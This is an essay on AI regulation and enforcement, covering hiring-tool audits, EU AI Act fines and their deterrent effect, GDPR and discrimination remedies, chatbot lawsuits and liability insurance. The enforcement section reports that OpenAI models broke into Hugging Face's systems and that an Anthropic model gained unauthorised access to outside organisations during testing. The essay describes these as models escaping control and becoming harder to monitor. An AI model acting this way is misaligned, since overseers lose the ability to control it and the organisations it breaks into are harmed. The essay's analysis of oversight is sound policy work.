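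The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness. Still, New York could copy most of the design by charging a fee for each tool, assigning auditors at random and having a second auditor repeat one in ten audits using the same records.

Accreditation would address auditors' incompetence more than their dependence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposes a national board to accredit and oversee AI auditors, and a system for reporting incidents. An accredited auditor who generated applicants' scores at random could lose the right to carry out audits. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit in a standard format to a public archive run by the enforcing agency. They had found new audits replacing old ones at the same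 web address, which erased the earlier results.

Cost is a serious objection to audits and, as with the AI Act's paperwork, it weighs most on small vendors. One audit per tool would be cheaper than one per employer, but it would miss differences in how employers use the tool. Connecticut has chosen a cheaper approach. Its new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers still have some reason to test. A reasonable compromise would be to require basic figures from everyone and full audits only for widely used tools or those with worrying figures.

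### Protecting researchers

Researchers can check a system without the provider's consent but may face legal risks. American academics wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms of use prohibited. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under the main US law against hacking. The sites could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

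In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Attackers might claim to be researchers, but independent reviewers could approve researchers in advance, and the promise wouldn't cover anyone who used a flaw to cause harm. A statute would be more reliable, because a company could withdraw its promise after an embarrassing result.

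### Checking computing power and test results

The strictest duties in the EU and California depend on how much computation was used to train a model, a figure that developers calculate themselves. A government could check it roughly against records of chips and electricity. If one chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. A developer could hardly hide training on that scale from an inspector with access to its data centres, although it could split the work among several cloud companies.

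Yonadav Shavit proposes a more exact method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on. The developer would later give an inspector an account of the whole training run, and the inspector would rerun short sections to see whether they produced the recorded weights. This could also show whether the developer had trained on forbidden data. But the method would require changes to chips or their software and a register of who owns them, so no government could introduce it quickly.

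Test results are easier to check, because a government laboratory can repeat a developer's tests if it has the model and enough skilled staff. Companies object that such checks expose their secrets. For a hiring tool, this objection is weak for selection rates, which reveal almost nothing about how the software works. It is stronger for the scoring criteria, because applicants who knew them could tailor their CVs. Auditors can examine the criteria in confidence, as accountants examine a company's books, and publish only their conclusions.

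Security is a good reason for caution when inspecting powerful models. Each extra copy of a model's weights could be stolen, and a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. Inspectors can reduce the risk of theft by working on the developer's premises and computers. They must then confirm that the model they test is the one the developer plans to release. They could do this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files of weights. Even a tiny update changes the hash, so the developer would have to record every version it released, and the inspectors would have to decide which changes required a new test.

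## Penalties and the capacity to impose them

If inspectors find that a developer has released a different model from the one they tested, they can report it, but the report has little effect on the developer unless an authority can act on it. Under the AI Act, authorities can fine companies and order them to correct a product or take it off the market. Whether these powers make companies comply depends partly on the size of the penalties and partly on how likely a company thinks it is to face one.

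### The ceilings on fines

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act's rules on fines as amended in July 2026. For a large company, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited practice, such as social scoring | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million |
| Breaking most other duties of providers and deployers | 3% or €15 million |
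| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Any breach by the provider of a general-purpose model | 3% or €15 million |

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for the first three kinds of breach is the lower of the two figures. Providers of general-purpose models face the higher figure whatever their size. If the hiring tool's vendor is a small company with a turnover of €10 million, it risks at most €300,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. A vendor with a turnover of €300 million that is too large for the lower limit risks up to €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover.

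These are maximum fines, and the actual fine may be far lower. National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on AI systems, have to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether the company reported it and what the company gained or saved by it.

The rules are weaker for some public bodies. Each member state decides whether and how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The list of duties covered by the 3% ceiling also omits Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. A city council that bought the hiring tool and skipped this assessment would face whatever penalty national law provides, which might not be a fine.

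### From a request for information to a fine

The European Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. Its powers come mainly from four articles of the Act, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. They form a rough ladder:

1. **Request information.** The Commission can demand a model's documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies.
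2. **Evaluate the model.** If that information isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, including to source code if the Commission asks for it.
3. **Require corrections.** The Commission can require a provider to meet its duties on documentation and copyright, or to reduce a systemic risk.
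4. **Restrict or withdraw the model.** It can require the provider to limit sales in the EU, stop them or recall the model.
5. **Fine the provider.** It must first show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for a breach without first requiring corrections, and it can also punish a refusal to answer a request for information, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. But it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it couldn't use that power without the staff to evaluate models.

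A case can also end by agreement. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it uses any of the first four powers. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus added daily penalties for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* gives the limit as 5% of average daily turnover, and the penalties can continue until the company submits to an inspection, answers a question or obeys an order. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is about €2.7 million a day.

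### When a fine deters

The usual way to calculate deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a company cares only about money, it will break a rule whenever the gain, G, exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty, p, multiplied by its size, F. The penalty therefore deters only if

p × F > G, or p > G/F

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can save €100 million by skipping a required assessment of its model. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, so it deters the developer only if the chance of having to pay it exceeds one in six. A single penalty of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, would not deter the developer even if it were certain, because the developer would still be about €99 million better off.

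A one-in-six chance of a fine is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the Commission must succeed at several stages. If it discovers half of all such breaches, pursues half of those it discovers, and wins and collects in two-thirds of the cases it pursues, the overall chance is one in six. If any one of these rates were lower, the breach would be profitable.

The calculation also assumes the maximum fine. If the developer expects to pay a tenth of that, €60 million, breaking the rule is profitable even if the Commission catches every offender. National authorities must, where appropriate, consider the gain from a breach when they set a fine, which could keep breaches from being profitable. The article on fines for model providers doesn't mention the gain, although it requires fines to be "dissuasive".

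Delay weakens the fine further, because the developer saves the money now but pays years later. If the case takes five years and the developer could earn 10% a year on the money, a €600 million fine costs it only about €373 million in today's terms, so the chance of a fine has to exceed 27% to deter it. The developer can't easily wait for the case to expire, though. The AI Office has five years to act against a breach involving a system it supervises, counted from the end of the breach if it continues. Under a draft described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years.

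By the same formula, cheap duties are easier to enforce. If a developer would save only €1 million by not publishing a document, a one-in-600 chance of being fined is enough to deter it. Large fines are therefore most likely to get developers to complete paperwork and least likely to get them to do expensive testing, which matters more for safety.

### What the formula leaves out

Companies often break a rule more than once. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year has a 41% chance of being caught within five years, but by then it may have saved €500 million. The expected fine grows as fast as the savings only if the Commission treats each skipped assessment as a separate breach or sharply increases the fine for a long breach. SB 53's penalty applies to each violation, but California would have to prove well over a hundred violations to offset a saving of €100 million.

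Losing the market can cost a developer much more than a fine. If it makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, withdrawing for two months would cost it about €830 million in revenue, though it would save some running costs. But withdrawal also hurts European companies that have built products on the model, so the Commission might hesitate to order it. A developer that expects this hesitation will take the threat less seriously.

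Reputation matters more for some companies than others. A hospital or bank might avoid a model whose developer had skipped a safety assessment, even if the fine was small. The hiring tool's vendor has less to fear because its customers are employers, who may never hear from the applicants the tool treats badly.

Conscience will also lead some engineers to refuse to skip an assessment, whatever the expected fine, and others to report colleagues who skip one, which raises p. A small fine may weaken this motive. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. The study didn't cover companies or fines of €600 million, but it is a reason to doubt that a token penalty is always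 better than none.

### The first four months of enforcement

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The detailed procedure followed eight days later in a regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers access to models, the choice of independent experts and companies' right to see the case against them.

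According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". The requests suggested that the Office now expected providers to have their documents ready.

Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies in July. Both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews investigation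 described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

Uuk reports that the Commission asked for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

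No fine had followed by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so it may not apply to them. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the probability of a fine (p) is zero during one of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, and the size of the fine makes no difference at that stage.

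Other EU laws may produce a result sooner. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation concerned sexually explicit images made with X's AI tool, Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Staff, complaints and national authorities

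The chance of a penalty depends heavily on how many people are looking for breaches. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or 38 by another count (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). Earlier in the year, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

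Such a team can send questions to every major developer and read the answers, but repeating the developers' tests on each new model would take far more people and computing power. In June, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). But its members have other jobs, so they can't replace full-time investigators.

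The Commission also relies on people outside the Office to report breaches, and has opened three channels for them:

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees and contractors | Yes, if they wish |
| Complaint tool | Anyone, about AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | No |

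The whistleblower tool, launched in November 2025, is open to contractors and shareholders as well as staff (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). It is the only anonymous route (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). The hiring tool's vendor could use the downstream channel if the developer of the underlying model refused to supply the required documentation (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

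A rejected applicant normally has to complain to a national authority instead, because the AI Office doesn't supervise most hiring tools. In some countries she might not have known which authority to write to. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the other states until December 2027, when applicants will start to need these authorities for most complaints about hiring tools. But the ban on inferring applicants' emotions already applies, and even with fines of up to 7% of turnover, it has little force in a country where no authority is ready to enforce it.

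### What happened to data-protection fines

European privacy regulators have been fining AI companies for several years under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Two companies' cases show what can go wrong after a regulator announces a fine.

| Company | Regulator and year | Fine | What followed |
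|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy, 2024 | €15 million | A court in Rome annulled it in 2026 |
| Clearview AI | Italy, Greece and France, 2022 | €20 million each | No public sign of payment |
| Clearview AI | France, 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first French decision | No public sign of payment |
| Clearview AI | Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | No public sign of payment |

Clearview, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for police forces. It has no office in the EU and argues that EU law doesn't apply to it. Its EU fines total nearly €96 million, but it keeps no assets in Europe, so regulators can't easily seize any. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In Britain, which has its own version of the law, a tribunal overturned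 a £7.5 million fine on Clearview in 2023 on grounds of jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025.

OpenAI's case is a better guide to the AI Act, because the company has many European customers and can't ignore the authorities. The Italian regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to report a data breach. OpenAI called the resulting fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned.

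An earlier order from the same regulator worked much faster than the fine. In March 2023 it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Within about a month OpenAI had added clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and the service returned. The fine came about 20 months later and was overturned in court. This suggests that restricting a product can change a company's behaviour before a fine is decided, if the company wants to keep selling there, though one case can't prove a general rule.

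These cases show why a developer estimating p would consider whether a fine would survive appeal and be collected, as well as the chance of detection. They aren't a representative sample, though, and how the courts treated one privacy fine doesn't predict how they will treat fines under the AI Act.

### Whether to use every power

Some politicians and campaigners want the Commission to escalate quickly. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The open letter that Uuk describes, whose supporters include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, asks the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

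The deterrence calculation supports them, because developers will put the chance of a fine well below one in six if they see that serious incidents lead only to questions. The summer's voluntary cooperation also produced documents that the AI Office considered inadequate.

Supporters of cooperative supervision can reply that 36 people depend on developers to explain models that even the developers only partly understand. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If disclosure leads straight to a fine, the next company may disclose less and have its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as possible. Losing an early court case over the research exemption would also weaken the Commission in later cases.

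The point about disclosure is a good reason to reduce fines on companies that report their own failures, but it doesn't justify never fining anyone. National authorities already have to consider whether a company reported its own breach. The rules on model providers don't include this factor, so the Commission could publish a policy that promises a specific reduction.

The two approaches also depend on each other. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails, and that persuasion works best when companies know that severe penalties are available. The AI Act's structured dialogue and binding commitments fit this model well. So far, though, developers have seen the Commission use only the mildest of its formal powers.

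The Commission's best next step is probably to evaluate a model that is already on sale in the EU. It wouldn't have to prove intent or negligence first, and the developer would find it much harder to invoke the research exemption. An evaluation would also give the Commission its own evidence, which it would need before it could require a developer to reduce a systemic risk.

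## Remedies for people who are harmed

If the Commission evaluated a model and made its developer reduce the risks, people the model had already harmed would get nothing, and any fine would go to public funds. To get compensation, those people normally have to bring their own claims.

Suppose the hiring tool rejects an applicant who spent three years caring for a parent, and she suspects the gap in her CV is the reason. To get compensation, she has to find out that software scored her, learn why her score was low, show that this broke the law and identify who must pay.

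### Getting the score and an explanation in Europe

From December 2027, *Article 26* of the AI Act will require the employer to tell her that it used the tool. Before then, she can use the GDPR to request a copy of the personal data the employer holds about her, which it must normally provide within a month and free of charge. That includes data the employer has produced itself, such as a score.

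She can learn little from a score of 58 without an explanation. The GDPR most clearly gives people a right to an explanation when a decision is "based solely on automated processing" and significantly affects them. It bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer might try to avoid the rule by adding a human reviewer in name only, as with the government policies that Green surveyed.

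SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores, but banks formally decide on the loans, so it could look as if neither had made an automated decision. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023) announced the court's ruling that the score itself is an automated decision if SCHUFA's clients give it "a determining role". *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, 2023) called the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions too. For example, a hiring tool has in effect decided on most applications if a recruiter reads only the top-scoring tenth, but probably not if she reads every application and often disagrees with the score.

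In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the Court explained what people are entitled to be told about automated assessments. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The company that assessed her explained only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

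The Court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and what procedure it had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the rejected carer, an explanation of that kind might read:

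> You scored 58, and the cut-off was 65. Without the three-year gap in your employment, you would have scored 71.

An employer can't refuse outright by calling the method a trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the employer must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. But enforcing the right can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in the phone customer's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to tell her.

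### When a recruiter makes the decision

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person decides with the software's help. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone affected by the decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system, affect them significantly and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring decisions can meet all these conditions.

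The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore argues that the GDPR may limit its practical effect. This slightly underrates the right, because Article 86 covers cases where a recruiter treats the score as one factor among several, and the GDPR's ban on automated decisions is least likely to apply there. A greater weakness is that the explanation might tell the applicant very little. An employer might satisfy Article 86 by saying that the tool ranked her 400th and that a recruiter then preferred candidates with more recent experience.

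It isn't clear whether she can use this right yet. The amended timetable, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but doesn't mention Article 86. Read literally, the timetable means the right has applied to high-risk systems since August 2026, but hiring tools don't legally count as high-risk until December 2027. The exemption for tools already on sale may delay her right further.

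### Proving discrimination in Europe

EU law doesn't protect carers as a group, but it prohibits indirect sex discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one sex without adequate justification. Marking applicants down for career gaps may qualify, because women take career breaks more often than men. A woman who brings a claim doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. She has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it.

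The explanation above would give her the first of those facts, and national statistics on career breaks might give her another. The tool's selection rates for men and women would be better evidence, but only the employer and the vendor have them. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. It added that a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

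A rejected applicant may not win much. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997) the Court allowed countries to cap compensation at three months' pay for applicants who wouldn't have got the job anyway, though not for those who would. Most applicants for a popular job are in the first group. Deadlines can also be short. Germany's equality law of 2006 gave applicants two months from the rejection to make a claim, and waiting for a reply to a GDPR request could use up one of those months.

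She can also claim compensation under the GDPR for breaches of its rules, but she would have to show that the breach damaged her. Complaining to a regulator is cheaper and may force the employer to answer her questions, but it won't recover her lost wages.

### The case against Workday

In the United States, no general federal rule requires employers to tell applicants that software scored them, although some states and cities require notices. A lawsuit against the vendor Eightfold AI could change this. The plaintiffs allege that the company used AI to compile reports on applicants without their knowledge and ranked them by "likelihood of success" (HR Dive, 2026). They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and correct certain reports that companies sell to employers. If the Act covers these scores, applicants would gain something close to the European right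 of access.

An applicant who wants to sue for discrimination must normally complain first to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). She can't expect much help from the agency with a claim based on a tool's results. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop relying on *disparate impact*, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The order doesn't repeal any statute, so she can still go to court herself.

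In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, instead of the employers that had rejected him. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and every one had turned him down. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of their hiring to the software, which recommends some candidates and rejects others.

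The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what a plaintiff has to prove in an age case:

1. A practice has a significant disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The plaintiff can identify the specific practice.
3. That practice caused the disparity.

The order allowed people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 to join the age claim. Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is the same question for all of them, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations. Workday objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep them uninformed.

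In March 2026 Lin also held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that it doesn't, so a higher court may have to settle the question. A later ruling let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law as well, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for much larger classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because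 the data that the parties exchanged don't include it. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 5% to 3%, she would be at a large disadvantage but could hardly notice it, because 97 in 100 employers would reject or ignore her instead of 95. The lack of data on age does more damage to the plaintiffs' case, because they have to show a disparity between age groups. They may be able to estimate age from graduation dates, but Workday could dispute those estimates too.

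Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, each member would have to sue alone, and few could afford an expert to analyse the software. Someone who wins a disparate-impact claim can receive back pay and an order to be hired or reconsidered, but no damages for distress. A rejected applicant suing alone would therefore often spend more on the case than she could win.

### Fault, defects and the harms left out

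Outside discrimination and privacy law, a person harmed by software mostly depends on general liability rules. Under *fault* liability, she must show that someone failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict* liability the defendant pays even if it was careful. Product liability is usually strict, but she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

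The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles a long dispute by treating software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists standalone software, online services and AI systems among the products it covers. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates while they control the software.

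Claims also become easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the AI Act could help an injured person win. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

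These rules do little for the rejected carer:

| Harm | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for professional use | Yes |
| Lost money alone, such as wages from a job she didn't get | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone | No |

If the rejection led to diagnosed depression, she could argue that the Directive covers her illness. She would still have to convince a court that a biased score makes a product "defective", which here means unsafe. The exclusion of financial loss also matters for AI agents that spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for the money the agent loses.

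Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products marketed after that date. Austria will almost certainly be late, because its government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria legislates, an injured Austrian can't rely directly on the Directive against a private company, but may be able to sue the state for the delay.

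The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, and the Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. Discrimination law fills part of this gap by making the employer disprove a presumption of discrimination, though it may not reach a vendor that employs none of the applicants.

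### Chatbots and suicide

Lawsuits over chatbots test whether ordinary product law already requires chatbots to be humane. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. She argued that the app's design was defective, partly because it didn't properly check users' ages.

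The companies replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

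Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence on it and failed to stop conversations in which he discussed suicide. OpenAI denied liability that November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families sued OpenAI the same month.

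The theory behind these claims is sound up to a point. A manufacturer must design against foreseeable dangers, and a distressed teenager is a foreseeable user of a chatbot that imitates a friend. A court can ask whether a safer design was feasible, such as one that ends the conversation and offers a human contact. Causation is harder to prove, since suicide seldom has one cause. Families may also lack the full conversations. Bot Mutiny describes a complaint over Google's Gemini involving a 13-year-old girl. The complaint relies on school logs, which show the chatbot's replies only where the girl had copied or repeated them.

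Product law also protects only people who suffer serious harm. A chatbot that deceives a lonely user into thinking it loves him may be inhumane without causing an injury that a court would recognise. California therefore began requiring operators of companion chatbots in January 2026 to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

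### A court that stopped a whole system

A court can sometimes stop a system altogether, as well as award compensation after the harm. The Dutch government's SyRI software linked records on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil society organisations and a trade union federation sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

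The state had refused to reveal how the software calculated risk, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But without knowing how the software calculated risk, neither the court nor the people affected could check the system or rule out discrimination, so the state had failed to justify such a large intrusion. The claimants didn't have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

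The opposite is true in the Workday case, where missing data hurts the plaintiffs. The cases differ because a government must justify interfering with private life, while Mobley has to prove his case against a private company. Organisations could also sue in the public interest, so no benefit claimant had to pay for the lawsuit. The carer might win a similar judgment if a Dutch ministry used the hiring tool, but would be much less likely to if a supermarket did.

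### Insurance for the worst harms

None of these remedies would work after a catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay for the damage. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers of the most dangerous systems be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. He also proposed that courts be able to award extra damages after a smaller accident that might have been a catastrophe.

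Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million. Suppose the model also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same danger. Extra damages of $9.8 billion after such an accident would add $98 million to the developer's expected loss, raising it to the full $100 million. This would make the developer take the full risk into account while it could still pay.

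The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody knows, and a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first. Compulsory insurance is supposed to help by making developers pay for risk in advance. An insurer would have a reason to inspect the model, charge less for better safeguards and refuse to cover a reckless developer, who then couldn't operate.

Insurers may be unable to price the risk, however. They have no record of AI catastrophes, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Weil responds that a developer who can't get a model insured shouldn't release it. That rule would put the burden of uncertainty on whoever creates the danger, but it would also let a few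 insurers block a model's release, perhaps only because they know too little about it.

Nuclear power shows how much insurance can cover. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers also had little experience of reactor accidents. They pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Today the operator of each large American reactor must carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total.

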